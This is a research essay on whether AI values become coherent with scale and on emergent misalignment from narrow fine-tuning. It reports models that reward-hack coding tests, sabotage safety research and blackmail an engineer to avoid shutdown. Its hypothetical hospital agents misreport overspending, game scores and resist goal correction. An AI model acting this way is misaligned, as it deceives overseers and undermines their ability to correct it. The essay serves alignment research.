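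The result can also depend on the order of events. Ruthenis describes a man who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them. He would flee from a real spider, but he lives where there are hardly any, so he concludes that he likes spiders. When he moves to a country full of them, he may decide that he likes them only from a distance, or he may suppress his fear because it conflicts with his settled view of himself. If he had met real spiders from the start, he might have concluded that they are mildly interesting but frightening.

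Both sides expect agents to start with many context-dependent values, and both expect capable agents to reduce the conflicts that harm them most. Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require a goal, Shah thinks training will probably produce goal-directed systems anyway, and Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory. They mainly disagree about what happens to the original values. Turner expects shards to block any compromise that would foreseeably undermine them. Ngo thinks some shards could form a coalition that leaves others, including the ones people would most like to keep, with almost no influence.

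## Whether preferences and failures become more coherent with scale

If capable agents resolve the conflicts among their values, stronger language models should already show some sign of it. Researchers have looked for signs in the preferences models state when asked to choose, and in the errors models make when they attempt the same task many times. Researchers call both measures "coherence", but the two have little in common, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

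### Fitting a utility to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders, to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome.

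The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them. They then concentrated on pairs that looked close and on outcomes they had compared only a few times.

To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

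where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the $500,000 has a mean of 1 and the kayak a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the money 84% of the time. If both are 2, it should do so only 69% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If they also predict choices that were left out of the fit, a single scale describes the model's preferences well.

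They predicted those choices better in more capable models. Such models also had firmer preferences, and their utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled outcomes in threes to look for the circular preferences that money-pump arguments rely on. The chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that chose between the outcomes in each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

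These trends don't isolate the effect of capacity. Most of the graphs plot coherence against a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the models differ in training data and methods as well as size. A weak model may also misread some of the options when asked for its preferences. If so, better reading would make its answers more consistent even if its preferences stayed the same.

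Coherent preferences can also be unintended. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the content of these preferences depends more on the data than on any general tendency of capable systems.

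### The same question in other words

Preferences that changed with the wording of a question would be poor evidence of values. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether this happened with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by asking the questions in seven languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and changing the labels of the options. They also placed questions after long stretches of unrelated software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so it is unlikely that the preferences came from one particular prompt. However, a test of only two models provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

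The order of the options mattered more. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to pick whichever was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when a tie isn't allowed, and support this by showing that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better across many models. That seems reasonable, but it means they count a choice determined entirely by position as a tie, not an inconsistency.

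### Changing what is on offer

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applies a harder test, which changes the outcomes themselves. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and also prefers an improved version of A, called A+, to A itself. It should then prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences are circular.

They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best. A recession, for example, could range from severe to mild. They kept the 100 sets of versions, or "ladders", that GPT-5.5 put in the intended order. They then compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

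Their main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves in which the win rate never falls as the version improves. A single drop from 0.50 to 0.48 makes a curve fail. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, meaning that about 2,230 of its 3,000 curves had no drop. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, or about 1,760 curves. The table gives the scores of every model tested both with and without reasoning:

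| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning affected scores more than size did. The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle model scored highest in both columns. Reasoning helped other models only a little, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which has no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

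Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale. They note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and they conjecture that this imitation makes the small models more coherent. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining scored 10.1%, far below the hybrid, which suggests that later training matters a lot. But they scored that version from its output probabilities, which give finer-grained win rates. These would seldom tie, which probably made the test harder to pass.

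These scores conflict with the earlier study less than they seem to. Each curve has six steps, and if every step had the same independent chance of a drop, a score of 58.6% would correspond to a chance of about 8.5% per step, and 74.3% to about 4.8%. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are also much more alike than three outcomes drawn at random from 500, so reversals should be more common. The models still responded to the improvements. A curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.932, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 99.4% of the time. Its preferences seem to be in roughly the right order, with many small reversals.

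Another weakness of strict monotonicity is that flat curves pass. If a model prefers some fixed statement to every version of an outcome, the outcome's win rate stays at zero and so never falls. That preference may be coherent, since saving a life could reasonably outrank any version of a kayak, but flat curves make the scores hard to compare between models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning scored 25.3%, although 86.1% of its curves had a significant trend. Opus may have scored higher partly because its win rates seldom changed. It also wrote the ladders, which could have helped it.

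The results therefore count against a steady rise in coherence with size, but they don't establish which of these models is the most coherent.

### From stated preferences to choices

A model could state its preferences consistently without acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save if the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston caught fire, and checked whether it chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in just over 60% of cases, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. More capable models' free answers therefore matched their stated preferences more often, but even the largest models' answers often differed from them.

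The open-ended answers also only describe imaginary situations. A model might name the same famous painting in both formats because people write about it so often, even if the model has no tendency to protect paintings. Its answers don't show whether it would give up some other reward to save one. An evaluator could test this by giving an agent a task and checking whether it sacrifices progress on the task to bring about the outcome it says it prefers.

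### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, avoid stated preferences and study mistakes. In their view, an AI can fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

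Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose an agent runs repeatedly through a maze with a blue door and a red vase. It scores 1 for reaching the door and 0 for going to the vase. Error is the average squared difference between its score and 1. Hägele and colleagues use this form of error for programming tests that pass or fail.

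| Runs that end at the vase | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

In the last row, the agent's average score is 0.9, so its bias is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When a single outcome either succeeds or fails, incoherence equals 1 minus the failure rate. An agent that fails less often therefore counts as more incoherent, even though it goes to the same red vase in every failure in the table.

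Across several tasks, incoherence also depends on whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across many. For example, in a set of ten mazes, one agent might always go to the vase in the first maze and never in the others, while another goes to the vase in a tenth of its runs in every maze. Both fail in 10% of runs overall, but the first agent's incoherence is 0% and the second's is 90%.

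### Long reasoning, hard questions and large models

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. They collected about 30 answers per question.

Their most consistent finding was that models were more incoherent on questions that they reasoned about for longer and on software repairs that took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models answered more science questions correctly, but the relation between reasoning length and incoherence on those questions was almost the same at every model size.

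Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer answers are more incoherent. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, though accuracy was about the same in both. But when they instructed models to use a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. More reasoning evidently does not increase incoherence by itself, but an unusually long answer may be a sign that the model's reasoning has become confused.

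Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced variance, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but left bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, after taking it.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As models got larger, incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though they call that last trend noisy. Larger models made smaller errors on the hard questions too, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias. The Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with size.

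Incoherence can rise simply because a model fails less often, as in the vase example, so a rise on hard questions doesn't necessarily mean that larger models behave more erratically. This can't be the whole explanation, because on easy questions larger models made fewer errors and were also less incoherent. Presumably, their remaining errors on easy questions were mostly on ones they got wrong nearly every time.

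### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Commercial models differ in many ways, so Hägele and colleagues also trained their own transformers, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on identical data. The task was to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each network received its current position as a string of digits and had to output the next step in the same form.

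They then let each network follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, and compared its endpoints with the true lowest point. Bias and variance both fell as networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

This is the best-controlled test of size in either line of research, since the data and the training procedure stayed the same. But it measures something slightly different from the other experiments. The networks always produced their most probable output, so the variance comes from the starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one task. The training data also contained no rival goal, because every example came from an algorithm moving toward the true minimum. The experiment therefore can't show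 whether a larger network would learn an intended goal over a proxy that earned the same score.

The smallest networks also complicate the interpretation, because at some point they could no longer follow the correct path and got stuck. A network stuck far from the minimum may have a large bias because it lacks skill, without pursuing any other objective.

### The dispute over the measure

That last objection comes from an online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which also objects to the word "incoherence". A powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, even though it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Neither result matches the ordinary sense of the word, in which a coherent agent's actions fit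 together.

The critique also disputes the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent, because in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For example, it fell in the Gemma 3 models on four of the five groups of questions.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. In the comments, one of them suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and noted that they had not studied how few errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while a revised version uses "error-incoherence". The group's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent".

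Co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein defended the measure in a reply, saying it is meant to show what failures look like, independent of how often they happen. He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent. But he would still much prefer the powerful model with almost no bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. He considers the effect of size complex but the effect of task length extremely robust, so he expects errors to become less consistent as stronger models take on longer tasks. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

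The comparison within questions does not rule out another explanation for the effect of length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can be made to support almost any answer. Long answers would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same questions produce more varied long answers in unrelated models and in people.

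According to the critique, the paper also basically assumes that models won't deliberately hide a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That is true once the model acts on its goal. But if it behaves well whenever researchers test it, they will find only its ordinary mistakes, which might well be random.

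Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly specified rewards. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers want. More capability should shrink the first gap along with the variance, so the second would account for most of the remaining error. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the right answers were known. The agents that cheated in METR's tests and broke into Hugging Face may be examples of the second gap, in which case their persistent pursuit of a passing score wouldn't contradict the finding about random errors.

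### Random errors and general goals

One commenter on the critique argued that the measure is relevant to goal misgeneralisation, because a capable agent with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time. The CoinRun agent did roughly this when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. However, an agent can have a general proxy goal and still fail inconsistently, and it can fail consistently without having a goal.

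Suppose an agent is attracted to both doors and red things. In every new maze with a blue door and a red vase, it goes to the vase in half of its runs. Its incoherence is 50%, but its failures all have the same cause, and anyone who knew about the attraction to red could predict them in mazes of any shape. A second agent always turns left in one maze, always circles a pillar in another and always stops at the entrance of a third. Its incoherence is 0%, although its failures could come from three unrelated heuristics.

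The measure can't distinguish these agents because it compares repeated attempts at the same task and then adds up the results. Finding a general goal requires comparing failures across tasks, to see whether an agent's mistakes in one maze predict its mistakes in the next. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises a related objection, that the measure combines failures with different causes and different remedies.

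A larger network could also be more coherent on this measure without pursuing the intended goal any more closely. For example, it might go to red objects as often as a smaller network but vary less from run to run in each maze.

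## Why narrow training can change a model's behaviour everywhere

Failures are easier to compare across tasks when researchers cause them, by training a model to misbehave in one kind of task and checking whether it then misbehaves in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers never mentioned the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread of misbehaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

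The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a general disposition to be harmful. Every example was a coding request, so a model that had learned only the narrow rule would have scored just as well as one that had learned the general disposition.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the models broadly misaligned in their tests, which suggests that the misalignment depends on what the code implies about the assistant writing it. This contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and the educational version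 led to misaligned answers at least as often as the original insecure-code dataset (4.5% to 8.0% of answers, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

How often the effect appears depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the rate was roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. So the fine-tuned models still gave acceptable answers much of the time. Because the answers are only text, they are evidence of a disposition but not of a goal the models would plan to achieve.

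### Is the general change easier to learn?

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Neel Nanda and colleagues produced the effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. In a 2026 paper, Soligo and colleagues argued that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to the training task. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, the general solution had a lower loss and was more stable than the narrow one. If so, the narrow rule is harder to find and keep during training, so broad misalignment doesn't come from a model applying a simpler narrow rule too widely.

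In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrow solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs in which the model was better aligned on general questions while fitting the training data equally well. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' claim, although a narrow solution may exist that none of these schedules could reach.

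The effect doesn't require much trainable capacity either. Researchers often freeze a model's parameters and train a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a set-up from earlier work in which the only trainable part is a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. For a layer with a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix of parameters, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers and a rank-64 adapter has 655,360, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 26.2 million parameters.

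### Smaller adapters, broader misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the insecure code. They sampled 800 answers at each rank to the eight questions, none of which is about code:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
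| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

General misalignment was highest with the smallest adapter and lowest with the largest. The rate of insecure code, the behaviour in the training data, rose unevenly with adapter size. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning gave 0.3% misaligned answers, against 3.4% for a rank-32 adapter. This 3.4% differs from the 5.1% in the table, so small differences between ranks are weak evidence, but the overall trend is large.

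One proposed explanation is that when a model has little room to change, training can't build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a harmful character that the model can already represent and that is somewhat able to write such code. With more room, training builds the separate mechanism and doesn't need to strengthen the character.

To test this, they identified a direction in the model's internal activity that separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones, and measured how the training loss changes as activity moves in that direction. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so moving towards the harmful character made the training answers easier to predict. A random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, as expected if the character had become redundant. However, the slope on secure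 code was −0.37 before fine-tuning, so most of the apparent advantage is unrelated to harm.

Limited capacity therefore favoured the general disposition here, the opposite of what we would expect if it produced only narrow heuristics. But the result fits the broader description-length argument, because the change to a pretrained model that takes the least information to specify can be a very general one.

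The size of the pretrained model had the opposite effect to the size of the adapter. In the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Moving the 7-billion-parameter model towards the harmful character barely reduced the loss on insecure code, so a small adapter could gain little from it. The broadest misalignment came from combining a large model, which had learned more in pretraining, with a small adapter, which had little room to learn anything new. "More capacity" can therefore predict either more or less general misalignment, depending on whether it refers to the model or to the part being trained.

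The pattern also depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model about 24%, so extra room to change evidently didn't keep the training narrow. Another group found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that some training tasks are already close to general misalignment in a model's internal representations, so a model that learns the task becomes broadly misaligned however much room it has. They can't measure that distance in GPT-4o.

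More openly harmful training data did not necessarily lead to more misalignment. Of the four datasets tested with full fine-tuning, extreme-sports advice was rated the most openly harmful, but it produced a misalignment rate of 6.4%, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice. The slope of the loss after training ranked all four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates, with insecure code last. A random ranking would match one time in 24, and each dataset was trained with only one random seed, so this is a promising lead at best.

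Full fine-tuning may also differ from adapters in ways other than capacity. It moved the model's activity away from the harmful direction, even when the training code was secure, whereas every adapter trained on insecure code moved the activity towards it. Comparing adapters of different ranks therefore gives better evidence about capacity than comparing adapters with full fine-tuning.

### Ready-made characters

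A language model learns from novels, forum arguments and crime reports, and has to predict what all sorts of people would write. Pretraining may therefore give it representations of many characters, including malicious ones, in which case adopting one would take little further information. If the model had 1,024 characters, choosing one would take only 10 bits, however many parameters it needed to learn them all. Acting like that character only when writing code takes more bits to specify than acting like it everywhere, because it requires a condition as well as the choice of character.

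Nadaf looked for such a character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one cautious. Because the responses were identical, differences in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, he summarised these differences as four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

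Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning used something already present in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have learned a narrow rule if the character had been unavailable. The character also may not have come from pretraining, because the model had already been trained as an assistant.

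Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pretraining data in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found internal features that harmful fine-tuning amplifies in four open models, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text that activates them. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, so the features affect behaviour, but the search can't show that those stories created them.

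Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply become a different character, distance and format should matter less.

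The correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest, so answers to individual questions are harder to predict than the group averages. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. In the prompted models, the correlation with distance averaged close to zero, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in another model. Olmo's correlation was similar when it was fine-tuned instead.

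Their results count against a single character that takes over everywhere, but they don't rule out one that becomes more active in situations resembling the training data, roughly as shard theory would predict. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that the harmful directions from different datasets overlapped only partly, so there may be several related characters.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour at work

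In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported emergent misalignment from more realistic training. Their models learned by reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks with exploitable tests, the same kind of score-seeking evaluators have found in commercial systems. The models then went beyond cheating, for example by sabotaging safety research. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), after standard safety training the model behaved safely on chat-like prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions as well as answering.

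The safety training had removed only part of the disposition to behave badly. If its examples were mostly conversations, they would rule out behaving badly everywhere, but would leave open how the model should act when given tools and a task. A model could satisfy them by learning to behave well only in chat.

Dubiński and colleagues found similar conditions in simpler experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when a prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the question look more like the training data, the rate was 25.0%. In another experiment, the training data mixed normal recipes with poisonous recipes for fish. The model answered harmlessly when a user was bored on a road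 trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The ordinary examples rule out being harmful everywhere, but they don't determine where the harmful behaviour should stop. "Harmful in fish recipes" and "harmful in anything to do with the sea" fit the data equally well. The model evidently learned something between a narrow rule and a general disposition, and researchers would have missed this if they had tested it only with the usual questions.

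In one test, later training on good examples worked better than the mixed training. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, the model that had previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. That rate was higher than without the prompt, but the prompt had a much weaker effect than it did after the mixed training.

Some misalignment stays narrow. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that harmless training examples could make models misbehave, but mostly on the subject of those examples. In the main exception, safety training raised the share of misaligned answers about privacy to 13% in one small Llama model, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy itself.

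### Changing what the training implies

Researchers can also limit what a model learns by changing its training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they instead added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it after training, the model wrote in capitals but in English. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code prevented most of the general misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

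The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the harmful answers less surprising. If the model already expects a malicious assistant to write insecure code, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt. The model's size and the harmful answers are the same whether or not the prompt is used in training, so neither capacity nor the answers alone can determine how far the behaviour spreads.

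The method also works for cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, unless their training prompt described cheating as acceptable. With that prompt, models still learned to cheat but were about as well aligned as models that never did. A team that repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' work found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the method may depend on the model or the set-up.

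Teaching the model the same idea in advance did not help. Jose and Stastny first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model described cheating favourably and defended that view in debates, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. How a model describes a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of what else it will learn along with that behaviour.

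Changing the training prompt can create new conditions under which a model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These brought back misaligned answers, but did not cause them in the original model. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers, and the problem was smaller when the model had written the training answers itself. Only the exact training prompt then still triggered misalignment, in 11.6% of answers instead of 21.6%.

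### Networks with no characters to choose from

How much more efficient a general change is than a narrow one depends on what the model has already learned. The CoinRun agent started from random parameters, so it had no learned characters or goals to draw on. It had to learn to recognise the coin or the end of the level before it could pursue either, and a tight limit on its size would favour whichever took less capacity to learn. With a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model, the frozen parameters already contain nearly everything the adapter needs. Its results are therefore weak evidence about small networks that learn goals from scratch.

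In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from random parameters on artificial sequences that contained no human text and therefore no villainous characters. Each task had two possible kinds of answer, such as the first or the last step of a sequence, and they arbitrarily labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They taught the model to give the aligned answer for every task and type of sequence, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task on one type of sequence.

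The change spread to other types of sequence, so this kind of generalisation doesn't need human characters. It spread further for tasks the model had learned well and, for a hard task, when more of the pretraining data contained misaligned answers. It spread much less to different tasks, even when the sequences were similar. The artificial labels had nothing to do with harm, so nothing linked the misaligned answers in different tasks the way malice links insecure code and bad medical advice.

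This suggests that the effects of narrow training spread through connections a model has already formed. To test whether the same holds for goals, researchers could first train a game-playing agent to pursue many objects. They could then train small and large adapters for it on levels where the coin is always at the end. If existing goals explain the results in language models, the smallest adapters should mostly select a goal the agent already has, while an agent without the earlier training should show no such preference.

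## Whether general goals are easier or harder to align

If a small amount of training can shift a model's general disposition, a good intervention might improve its behaviour everywhere, just as a bad one can worsen it. Values tied to particular contexts would need correcting in each of them. General goals therefore seem easier to align, but a mistake in a general goal affects everything the model does.

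### Four agents and a hospital budget

Suppose a hospital tries out four AI agents as managers of its annual budget. They are equally skilled, and all have done smaller jobs there, such as ordering supplies and scheduling operations. The designers want them to improve patients' health as much as possible within that budget.

The first agent's context-bound values are mostly right. It is considerate when it schedules patients and thrifty when it buys supplies. But it also treats a budget like a supply order, so it cuts the hospital's interpreters because the spreadsheet shows only their cost. The second agent's context-bound values are mostly wrong. It flatters managers, leaves overspending out of its summaries and reclassifies late operations so that waiting times look shorter.

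The third agent has a compact goal, to improve patients' health. The fourth also has a compact goal, to get a high score in the hospital's published results, so it pays for treatments that raise the score and finds reasons to send the sickest patients elsewhere.

| Agent | What testing would reveal | How it fails | How correctable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-bound, mostly right | Good behaviour in the kinds of task tested, and little about others | Lapses when a new task activates the wrong habit | Fairly easy to retrain, one context at a time |
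| Context-bound, mostly wrong | Many unrelated faults, if the tests are varied | Often and inconsistently, so people may notice early | Slow, and repairs may hold only where people trained it |
| Compact, right | Good behaviour everywhere | Through factual mistakes | Accepts new facts, but has reason to resist a new goal |
| Compact, wrong | The same good behaviour, until a test separates score from health | Skilfully and in the same direction everywhere | One change would fix it, but it has reason to prevent that change |

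Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a problem much like the first agent's. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did other companies' models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of chat conversations and did not cover tasks where the model uses tools. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

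### One goal to inspect

A compact goal gives designers one thing to specify and look for inside the network. It also makes each fault they find more informative. Suppose budgeting involves 200 kinds of decision, and an agent gets 20 of them wrong. An evaluator who tests 20 kinds at random will find two faults on average, and has about an 11% chance of finding none, whether the agent's values are compact or context-bound. If each fault comes from a separate habit, repairing those two leaves 18. If they all come from a single goal, wanting a high published score, two failures may be enough to identify it, and replacing it would remove all 20.

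Good results also carry over to new contexts if the tests include cases that distinguish between possible goals. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an online essay, describes the aim as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can be confident about situations they can't check. Verifying that an agent had the right compact goal would give people that confidence.

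However, training a model on a goal that is easy to write down may have unexpected effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They trained copies of four open models, each copy on one value, then measured how support for the other values changed in scenarios where two values conflict.

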